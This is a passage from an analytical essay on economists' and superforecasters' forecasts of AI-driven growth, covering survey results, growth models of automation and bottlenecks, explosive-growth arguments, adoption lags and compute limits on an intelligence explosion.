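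The typical economist forecast a labor force participation rate of 55% after rapid progress, and gave a 10% chance that it would be 45.5% or less. With the 6% unemployment that economists expected, a rate of 55% means that about 52% of adults would be working two decades after the rapid scenario. This is much less extreme than the Metaculus forecast, in which only 39.7% of Americans have jobs five years after AGI.

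Among economists, 23% thought that growth would average at least 5% in 2025–2029 if AI advanced rapidly. These economists' median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 was 46.6%, compared with 58% among the other economists. The ten superforecasters who expected growth that fast had a median forecast of 30%.

### The five years nobody forecast

The growth forecasts cover 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, which leaves out the years that matter most for a fast takeoff. The rapid scenario describes AI at the end of 2030. If that level of AI counts as AGI and arrives on schedule, the next 60 months run from 2031 to 2035. AI might not yet have reached that level during the first forecast period, and it would have been available for about 15 years by the start of the second.

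The economists' median growth forecast of 3.5% a year for the late 2040s would also fit an economy that grew by 30% a year from 2031 to 2035 and then slowed to 3.5%. Karger and colleagues estimate that US output in 2050 would be 25% larger after rapid progress than in the unconditional forecast, but they draw a straight line between the growth rates for the two forecast periods, which rules out such a boom.

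Most respondents' written reasons are largely about why the effects would be slow, so they probably didn't have a boom in mind. At least one economist, though, argued that AI would raise growth most while businesses were adopting it, so growth in 2045–2049 would be much lower if adoption was largely complete by 2045 than if it happened during those years. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy early could therefore give a low forecast for the late 2040s.

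The study also has no question about when superintelligence would arrive. A respondent could expect it in 2031 and still forecast growth of 3.5%. The answers therefore don't conflict with the Metaculus forecasts for superintelligence.

### What the disagreement is about

Karger and colleagues conclude from their analysis that people disagree about future growth mostly because they expect the same AI to have different effects, rather than because they expect AI to develop differently. According to them, the economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that most of the disagreement was about how AI would develop.

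The analysis measures how widely growth could vary and then splits that variation into parts. It works as if someone picked a scenario (rapid or not rapid), then picked a forecaster, and then drew a growth rate from that forecaster's probability distribution for that scenario. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2045–2049, the variance of the result has four sources:

- Each forecaster's uncertainty about growth within a given scenario accounts for 75.3%.
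- Disagreement between forecasters about average growth within the same scenario accounts for 19.4%.
- Each forecaster's uncertainty about which scenario will happen accounts for 5.0%.
- Disagreement between forecasters about how likely the rapid scenario is accounts for 0.3%.

Most of the variation comes from uncertainty rather than disagreement. Nearly all of the disagreement is about what happens to the economy once the scenario is known. The gap between this and the remaining disagreement is even larger for labour-force participation in 2050, at 39.7% against 0.2%.

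The method could have produced a different result. In the study's invented example, forecaster A puts a 40% chance on rapid progress and expects growth of 8% with it and 2% without it. Forecaster B puts a 10% chance on rapid progress and expects growth of 6% with it and 2.4% without it. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress makes up 11% of the variance, and disagreement about its effects makes up only 3%.

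The real economists differ from A and B mainly in how much they think rapid progress matters. In the study's formula, the contribution from disagreement about AI progress simplifies to

$$\operatorname{Var}(p) \times (g_{\text{rapid}} - g_{\text{other}})^2$$

where $p$ is the probability that each forecaster gives to rapid progress, and the two values of $g$ are the group's average growth forecasts with and without it. In the survey, the difference in growth is only about one percentage point. A difference ten times as large would make this contribution a hundred times larger, even if everyone kept the same probabilities.

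So the finding applies to a group whose members mostly expect small effects. It provides little evidence about disputes between these economists and someone who expects 30% growth from AGI, or between two people who both expect that much growth but disagree about when AGI will arrive. Cunningham could be right about those disputes.

A simple comparison supports the study's reading of its sample. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability forecast overall growth of 2.6% for 2025–2029, compared with 2.2% among the rest. When both groups assumed rapid progress, the first group expected slightly less growth than the second, 3.3% against 3.5%.

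The result is less convincing for the late 2040s because the scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but leave the next two decades open. One economist wrote that the state of AI in 2030 would have very little bearing on its state in 2050. A superforecaster thought AGI by 2050 was more likely than not in every scenario. If two people both assume moderate progress to 2030, but one expects superintelligence in 2040 and the other expects a plateau, the analysis attributes their disagreement to economics when it is about AI.

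A related problem, Karger and colleagues point out, is that each scenario combines mental and physical abilities, so two people could have different AI in mind when they assume rapid progress. The researchers think the effect was limited because the written explanations show that respondents who didn't take the scenario literally usually departed from it in the same way, assuming faster cognitive progress and slower progress in robotics.

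### Why so little growth from so much AI

Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption to explain their forecasts. One noted that the median manufacturing company took 50 years to switch to electricity, and expected AI adoption to be faster but still too slow to change growth dramatically within five years. Another wrote that power plants and robots would have to be built first. These are good reasons for a low forecast for 2025–2029 but weaker ones for 2045–2049, because by then businesses would have had about 15 years to adapt, with AI to help them.

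Economists also mentioned an ageing population, less immigration, trade wars and climate change, which would hold growth down with or without advanced AI. These factors help explain why the forecasts are low in every scenario, but not why the forecast for rapid progress is only 1.5 percentage points higher than the one for slow progress.

Some economists doubted that output statistics would capture AI's benefits. Many uses of a chatbot involve no sale, and if AI makes a medical diagnosis much cheaper, the recorded value of that work may fall. Others expected the gains to go mainly to the rich, who spend a smaller share of their money, leaving too little demand for everything AI could produce. This argument depends heavily on policy, since governments could tax and redistribute the gains.

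A few respondents gave low growth estimates because they feared disaster. Respondents were supposed to enter −100% if human economic activity ceased. One economist entered −100% as the 10th percentile for the late 2040s and 20% as the best case, which the economist called "material utopia for all". A superforecaster thought there was a 40% chance of human extinction if anyone developed AGI. Neither expected AI to have a small effect, so a low estimate in this survey can come from someone whose views are close to those of people who predict a singularity.

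### Did respondents take the scenario seriously?

If AI could do years of research in weeks, run companies and repair plumbing, it is hard to believe that growth would still be only a percentage point above normal almost two decades later. Many respondents may have started from the historical average and moved up a little, without working out what such AI would do.

There is some evidence for this. The forecasting page displayed historical growth prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied on it too much. Superforecasters cited historical trends as their main reason. They also expected AI to assist with only 33% of work hours in 2050 after rapid progress, which seems very low for systems that by then would have outperformed office workers for 20 years. Economists expected 62%.

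The survey's error checks may have discouraged extreme answers a little more. The researchers flagged any central growth forecast above 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth, as possibly implausible and invited the expert to review it. Experts could keep their answers, however, and all the checks together changed the medians only slightly.

The best reply is that respondents had hours to think and gave specific reasons, many of them about obstacles that better AI doesn't immediately remove. The low figures for AI-assisted work could also make sense if most of the remaining jobs were in person, and economists expected care and service occupations to make up 57% of the labour force in 2050 after rapid AI progress.

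This reply is only partly convincing, because respondents who assumed slower progress in robotics than the scenario describes were forecasting the effects of weaker AI than they were asked to imagine.

Another objection is that the scenario is too modest. It requires only that a suitable AI system exists, at up to the hourly cost of a human professional, whereas Davidson's definition of full automation also requires enough chips to replace everyone who does the work. An economist who assumed no more than the scenario requires could imagine a limited supply of expensive AI workers, which would add to growth without transforming it. Models of explosive growth usually assume that AI labour is cheap and that companies can keep adding more of it. The low forecasts may therefore be reasonable answers to the question as written but poor guides to superintelligence. Karger and colleagues acknowledge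 that their scenarios may not cover the fastest progress that some people in the industry expect.

Forecasters' habit of underestimating AI progress is less of a problem here than in most surveys, because the conditional questions specify how much progress to assume. But no economy has ever had AI as advanced as the rapid scenario assumes, so economists have no track record of predicting its effects. Growth figures for 2025–2029 will provide the first partial check, but they can test the rapid forecast only if progress is rapid.

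Economists may already expect faster AI progress than before. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked a shorter version of the same questions. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main study, though the difference could be due to who was in each sample. Assuming rapid progress, the panel's economists expected 4.0% growth in the late 2040s and its AI experts expected 6.0%. Shifting ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress raises the main study's growth forecast by only about 0.15 percentage points, so news of faster AI progress would barely change these economists' overall forecasts unless it also changed their views on what such AI would do.

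## What growth models require before transformative AI becomes a singularity

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected very capable AI to add about one percentage point to growth. Growth models can produce that result, but under other assumptions they produce infinite output within a few decades. The outcome depends mainly on whether any essential task still needs people. AI that took over most tasks could make the world several times richer, after which growth would return to roughly its earlier rate. For growth to keep accelerating, AI has to replace people in nearly all tasks, including research, and research effort has to grow fast enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find.

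### Level, growth and acceleration

Suppose AI doubles world output over ten years, after which growth returns to its old rate of 3%. Economists call this a *level effect*. The world stays twice as rich as it would have been. If AI instead raised growth from 3% to 6% permanently, that would be a *growth effect*, and after a century output would be about 18 times what it would otherwise have been.

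Neither case is a singularity, because growth eventually settles down in both. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe two kinds of growth that never settle down. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. A Type II explosion is a mathematical singularity, in which output becomes infinite in finite time. They read Vinge as predicting Type II and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects a singularity around 2045, as predicting Type I.

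A level effect, meaning a one-off rise in output, can look like explosive growth while it lasts. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the usual threshold for explosive growth of 30% a year. A tenfold rise would meet that threshold if it took five years (58% a year) but not if it took ten (26% a year). For the first few years, economists couldn't tell from growth statistics whether the boom would end.

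### Half the tasks done for free

The size of the level effect depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, tasks are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Above one, enough of one task can replace another completely. Between zero and one, every task remains essential, and output is limited by the scarcest tasks, which economists call bottlenecks or weak links.

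Take an economy with two equally important groups of tasks and an elasticity of 0.5. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the amounts of work done in each group, output is

$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{0.5}{X_1} + \dfrac{0.5}{X_2}}$$

Both amounts start at 1, so output does too. If AI becomes infinitely productive at the first group, which is half of all tasks, and nothing else changes, the first term disappears and output only doubles, to 1/0.5 = 2. Spread over ten years, that doubling adds about 7% a year. After that, better AI adds nothing, and growth depends on how quickly people improve at the other half.

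Productivity doesn't have to be anywhere near infinite for this. If AI makes the first group ten times as productive, output already reaches 1.8.

If AI takes over 90% of tasks, output can rise at most tenfold (1/0.1). AI's productivity at those tasks matters more here than when it automates a smaller share. A tenfold improvement in the automated tasks raises output to 5.3 times its original level, and a hundredfold improvement raises it to 9.2 times.

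The calculations so far assume that workers displaced by automation stay idle. If they all move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there, the second group in the first example doubles in size, and output rises fourfold instead of twofold. With 90% automation, the last tenth of tasks gets ten times as many workers, and output rises 100-fold, as Erdil and Besiroglu also find. Over ten years, a fourfold increase is about 15% growth a year, and a 100-fold increase is about 58%.

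In general, if a share $f$ of tasks still needs people and the elasticity is $\sigma$, output rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)} \text{ if workers stay put,} \qquad \left(\frac{1}{f}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)} \text{ if they move.}$$

| Elasticity | 50% automated, workers stay | 50% automated, workers move | 90% automated, workers stay | 90% automated, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
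| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times | 10 times | 215 times | about 2,150 times |

(Davidson's range for how much automation speeds up research, from 1/(1 − *x*) to its cube, is the formula for workers who move, with elasticities from zero to two-thirds.)

The elasticity matters a great deal, and nobody knows it well. Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87, based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the US economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use 0.3 for a slightly different quantity, substitution between tasks. When machines get cheaper, companies also automate more tasks, which makes capital look like a better substitute for labour than one task is for another. Erdil and Besiroglu's range is therefore probably too high for this formula.

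Whether workers move to other jobs is almost as important. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity in cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise output by only about 18% if everyone else's work stayed the same. If the displaced workers and equipment became as productive as those already in the remaining two-thirds of the economy, the same formula would give nearly 80%. Accountants need time to retrain as electricians, so the lower figure is a better guide to the first year or two and the higher one to what is possible after a decade.

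The example also shows how GDP can understate a transformation. As the first group's work becomes free, people spend nothing on it, and it drops out of GDP. This is an extreme version of Baumol's cost disease, in which the sectors that improve fastest shrink as a share of the economy. Coey (2025) argues that stagnant overall growth is therefore consistent with AI transforming broad sectors and greatly raising living standards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that buildings, machines and infrastructure could multiply even if cost disease limited GDP growth.

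### What keeps growth accelerating

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one and some tasks always need people, AI's boost to growth is temporary. In Jones and Tonetti's example, people always have to do 5% of tasks, such as comforting a confused patient at night or running a kindergarten class. Output rises a great deal, but growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume this rate is 0.5% a year, which is slower than growth today.

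If AI can do everything, the picture changes completely. At present, an economy can reinvest its output in machines and research but can't quickly produce more workers, so each new machine adds less than the last. Once machines can do any job, companies can buy more labour as well. In a simple model from Erdil and Besiroglu, output is

$$Y = A K^{\beta}$$

where *K* is all capital, including AI workers, and *A* is the level of technology. Doubling *K* doubles output *β* times. Research raises *A*, but ideas get harder to find. They use an estimate that each doubling of research effort eventually produces only 0.32 doublings of productivity in the US economy. Growth then accelerates if

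$$\beta + 0.32 > 1$$

or in other words if *β* is above 0.68. If twice as many factories, robots and AI workers can produce twice as much, *β* is 1, which clears the bar easily.

Growth can keep accelerating even as ideas get much harder to find, because a larger economy pays for more AI researchers. The condition for this is easier to meet than Davidson's *r* > 1 condition for a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips is fixed. But the acceleration is likely to be slower, because the economy has to build the extra factories and chips.

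The difficulty of research could still prevent a singularity. Aghion and colleagues point out that AI might be much better than people at learning everything already known, which would remove one reason why research gets harder. But AI couldn't increase the number of ideas there are to discover. Some essential inputs may also be hard to improve for physical reasons. For example, computers became about 100 billion times faster after the Second World War, while power plants became only modestly more efficient, and thermodynamics limits further gains.

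A few models produce a singularity without full automation. With an elasticity of exactly one, Aghion and colleagues get a singularity once AI does a large enough share of tasks in production and research. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, output also goes to infinity after automation passes a threshold. According to the literature summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and others have a model in which bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough. This last result is the most interesting for a fast takeoff because it makes the speed of automation as important as its final extent.

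### An explosion that takes decades

Meeting the conditions for a singularity doesn't mean that one comes soon. Jones and Tonetti approximate the feedback with

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = g X^{\Phi}$$

where *X* is income (starting at 1), *g* is the initial growth rate and Φ measures the strength of the feedback. If Φ is above 1, income becomes infinite after

$$\frac{1}{(\Phi-1)\,g}$$

years. Their more aggressive case has Φ = 2.06 and initial growth of 4.2%, which gives about 23 years. For most of that time the economy looks fairly normal, and growth reaches 30% only about three years before the end. A singularity within 60 months of AGI would require growth of about 19% a year at the start, or much stronger feedback. A large, quick level effect could provide the initial growth, so the size of the first jump matters even to someone who mainly cares about what follows.

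The full simulations are slower still because the last bottlenecks take time to remove. In one, AI continues the pattern of automation in US business since 1950, and growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Even in this faster simulation, growth is not explosive in any five-year period before 2040.

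The faster of Jones and Tonetti's two "extreme" cases doesn't look like an upper limit. It assumes that machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do, whereas the efficiency of AI algorithms alone has been roughly tripling each year. Efficiency at training AI isn't the same as productivity in an average task, but the gap between these rates is large enough that AGI could automate the economy much faster than computers did.

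The simulations also rest on fragile measurements. The economists asked ChatGPT which tasks people had automated in each period, an approach they describe as heroic. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines over people in US business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. These numbers affect the simulated dates, but not the general finding that bottlenecks slow an explosion down.

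One reason to expect little acceleration is historical. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which discusses a recent essay by Charles Jones, stresses that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, engines, antibiotics and computers. The abstract of Jones's working paper, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), notes that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Jones nevertheless thinks that automating intelligence could well accelerate growth once AI has removed the vast majority of the weak links.

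Daron Acemoglu's estimate is lower than any of these. According to Jones and Tonetti, he expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points. After ten years, productivity would be about 1% higher on the first estimate and 7% higher on the second. Both estimates date from 2024 and cover the gradual use of AI for a limited set of tasks, so they provide little evidence about an economy with AGI.

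In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for whether a singularity is approaching, such as whether productivity growth is accelerating and whether capital is earning a rising share of income. He concluded that a singularity was not near. The evidence from capital's share has since become somewhat stronger. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of US business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. But a rising share has many possible causes, and growth may not give early warning. In their slower simulation, growth is almost identical with and without full automation for 75 years.

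### Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then both at the research group Epoch AI, take bottlenecks seriously but are much more open to explosive growth. They think it is about as likely as not by 2100 if AI can do nearly all human work, and they consider any probability below 20% unreasonably low. (Their introduction words the even odds as covering widespread automation as well, but the conditional version is the one they defend.)

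They give two arguments besides the feedback between output and research. One is the level effect, which would count as explosive if it came quickly. The other leaves out technological progress altogether and simply lets companies build more AI workers. In this model, growth exceeds 30% a year if

$$c \le s^{10/7} \times \$150{,}000$$

where *c* is the cost of the computing and electricity needed to match one average worker, and *s* is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. At 2023 hardware prices, and assuming that the human brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, *c* is about $15,000. A savings rate of 20% would then be enough, which is ordinary for a Western country.

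The result depends heavily on how much computation the brain is assumed to perform. At $10^{16}$ operations per second, which is also plausible, *c* would be $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced. If hardware prices keep halving every two and a half years, they will offset that tenfold difference in about eight years. The calculation also leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the computing hardware in the world in 2023 could have run at most 100 million such workers, fewer than the US labour force. Unless AI software becomes much more efficient than the brain, a large digital workforce will require new chip factories, and the time needed to build them matters far more over 60 months than over a century.

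Most of the review deals with objections. For each one, the table gives the main reply and the review's judgement of whether the objection will prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Reply | Will it prevent explosive growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | The incentives to adopt AI resemble those for nuclear weapons more than those for nuclear power. England banned exports of industrial machinery, and smugglers spread it anyway. | Unlikely |
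| Land, energy or physical capital will run short | Energy use could grow about 1,000-fold and built-up land about 100-fold. | Unlikely |
| Automation will be too gradual | Even a very wide gap between early and full automation should take at most 30 to 40 years to cross, and the last tasks bring the largest gains. | Unlikely |
| AI will be too unreliable or misaligned to use widely | People would have to keep about a quarter of tasks, and the elasticity would have to be about one-third. | Unlikely |
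| Official statistics will miss the growth | Revisions to GDP show little consistent bias, and free online content would have added only about 0.03 points a year to US growth. | Unlikely |
| Research will be harder than expected | A growing supply of AI workers could still raise output quickly. | Very unlikely |
| People will prefer goods and services from other people | Output would still rise about eightfold if this protected a quarter of tasks and the elasticity was one-third. | Very unlikely |
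| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | None of them let companies produce more labour by investing in it. | Very unlikely |
| Physics limits growth | The economy is still thousands of times smaller than the relevant limits allow. | Very unlikely |

The replies about unreliable AI and human preferences don't fit together well. In the first, keeping people in a quarter of tasks, at an elasticity of one-third, is enough to block explosive growth. In the second, the same numbers still allow it. The difference is how long the growth takes, since an eightfold rise in output is explosive if it takes less than about eight years but not if it takes twenty.

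Nine objections that are each unlikely to succeed can together leave the odds at only 50%. Five independent objections with a 13% chance each would be enough. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the objections aren't independent, because several work only if the elasticity is low. That makes it less likely that at least one succeeds, so their even odds must also reflect doubt about using growth models so far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

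The reply to the argument from history seems right, because labour is the one major input that economies can't expand by investing, and electricity didn't change that. But the reply applies only if AI can do nearly everything. An AGI that could do all cognitive work but not physical jobs like plumbing would still leave people as the bottleneck on growth.

Their estimate also concerns explosive growth by 2100, not within five years of AGI. Unless AGI arrives in the late 2090s, explosive growth within 60 months of it is only one way to get explosive growth by 2100, so on their view the probability of a boom that soon should be below 50%, and probably well below. Regulation and gradual automation could each delay a boom by ten years, which would hardly affect their forecast but would rule out a fast takeoff in economic terms. The 15% that the Metaculus quartiles imply for explosive growth five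 years after AGI is compatible with even odds by 2100.

### How long adoption takes

Growth models usually assume that companies use AI as soon as it is cheaper than people. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, treats diffusion, the time between a technology working and being widely used, as a separate delay. It measures this delay from when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to when it actually does half of them. Alexander gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. Logarithmic interpolation between these estimates gives about a 36% chance that it takes less than five years.

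The ten-year median is based on personal computers, which took about 20 years to reach most jobs after becoming invaluable for them. AI has spread faster so far. Alexander also expects AGI to help with its own adoption, since it could do the IT department's work, connect itself to a company's systems and plan staff training. Regulation is the main reason to expect a longer wait, although Alexander puts the regulatory delay for Waymo's self-driving cars at only about five years.

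Even rapid diffusion by this measure need not bring explosive growth. If cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, as Jones and Tonetti assume, AI that did half of it would do work worth about a sixth of GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, infinite productivity in that sixth would raise output by 20% if the displaced workers stayed idle and by 44% if they all moved to other work. Over five years, that adds about 4% or 8% a year, which would be an extraordinary boom by modern standards but far below 30%.

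In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard advanced AI as transformative, but they think society will change only as fast as its institutions and working habits can, however quickly capabilities improve. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by two of them published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and argues that in some areas adoption lags decades behind invention, often because of safety concerns.

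This account is persuasive for hospitals, courts and power grids, where a mistake can do serious harm and someone has to take responsibility for it. It is less persuasive for work such as software, where a new company can start with AI doing everything and doesn't have to reform an old organization. Alexander's point about AI managing its own adoption also gets stronger as AI improves, while the historical comparisons all involve technologies that needed people to install them. I am therefore wary of applying a lag of several decades to the whole economy, but a lag of more than five years seems more likely than not for much of it.

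### Superintelligence in an ordinary economy

None of this rules out a fast takeoff in capabilities. The first superintelligence could appear in a laboratory before hospitals had decided whether to use AGI. Astral Codex Ten's forecasts give a 25% probability that AI smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields will follow AGI within one year, 50% within four years and 75% within ten. That implies about 56% within five years, compared with 36% for AGI's diffusion. Alexander therefore expects that, in most scenarios, superhuman AI will arrive before ordinary AGI has finished spreading.

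Aghion and colleagues model an economy with cognitive and physical tasks, in which AI improves its own cognitive ability until it becomes unbounded. If physical tasks are essential, even unbounded intelligence may have only a modest direct effect on output. Economic growth takes off only if the superintelligence also finds ways to make physical work much more productive. An economist can therefore accept all of Good's predictions about machine intelligence and still forecast ordinary growth for some years afterwards.

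A laboratory has fewer obvious bottlenecks than an economy, because it doesn't need people for work such as comforting patients, and its managers can adopt a new system the day it is ready. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, computing for experiments and training, and data as inputs that could each slow the feedback loop in research. The effect of a shortage depends on another elasticity of substitution, between computing and research labour.

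*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, using data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In the version of its model that allows for experiments growing along with the largest AI systems, the elasticity is close to zero, so extra researchers are almost useless without extra chips. According to the paper, this result depends heavily on how research works. The dataset is also very small. If the estimate is right, though, millions of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips wouldn't produce an intelligence explosion.

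*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes making AI more capable from making it cheaper to run. Cheaper AI increases the number of automated researchers a company can afford, much as population growth increases the number of human researchers. In the paper's model, capability gains alone can't sustain an acceleration because the number of researchers stays fixed. Returns to research have to stay above one for both capability and efficiency.

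These bottlenecks also affect how much AI progress depends on the wider economy. If superintelligence requires many more chips and power plants than exist when AGI arrives, slow adoption could delay it by reducing the revenue that pays for them. If software improvements are enough, progress would hardly depend on the rest of the economy, and economic growth of 3% would be weak evidence against a fast takeoff. Slow growth wouldn't necessarily mean low risk either. Jones warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while making its dangers arrive sooner, since an attacker could do enormous damage by breaking only one link, such as the financial system.
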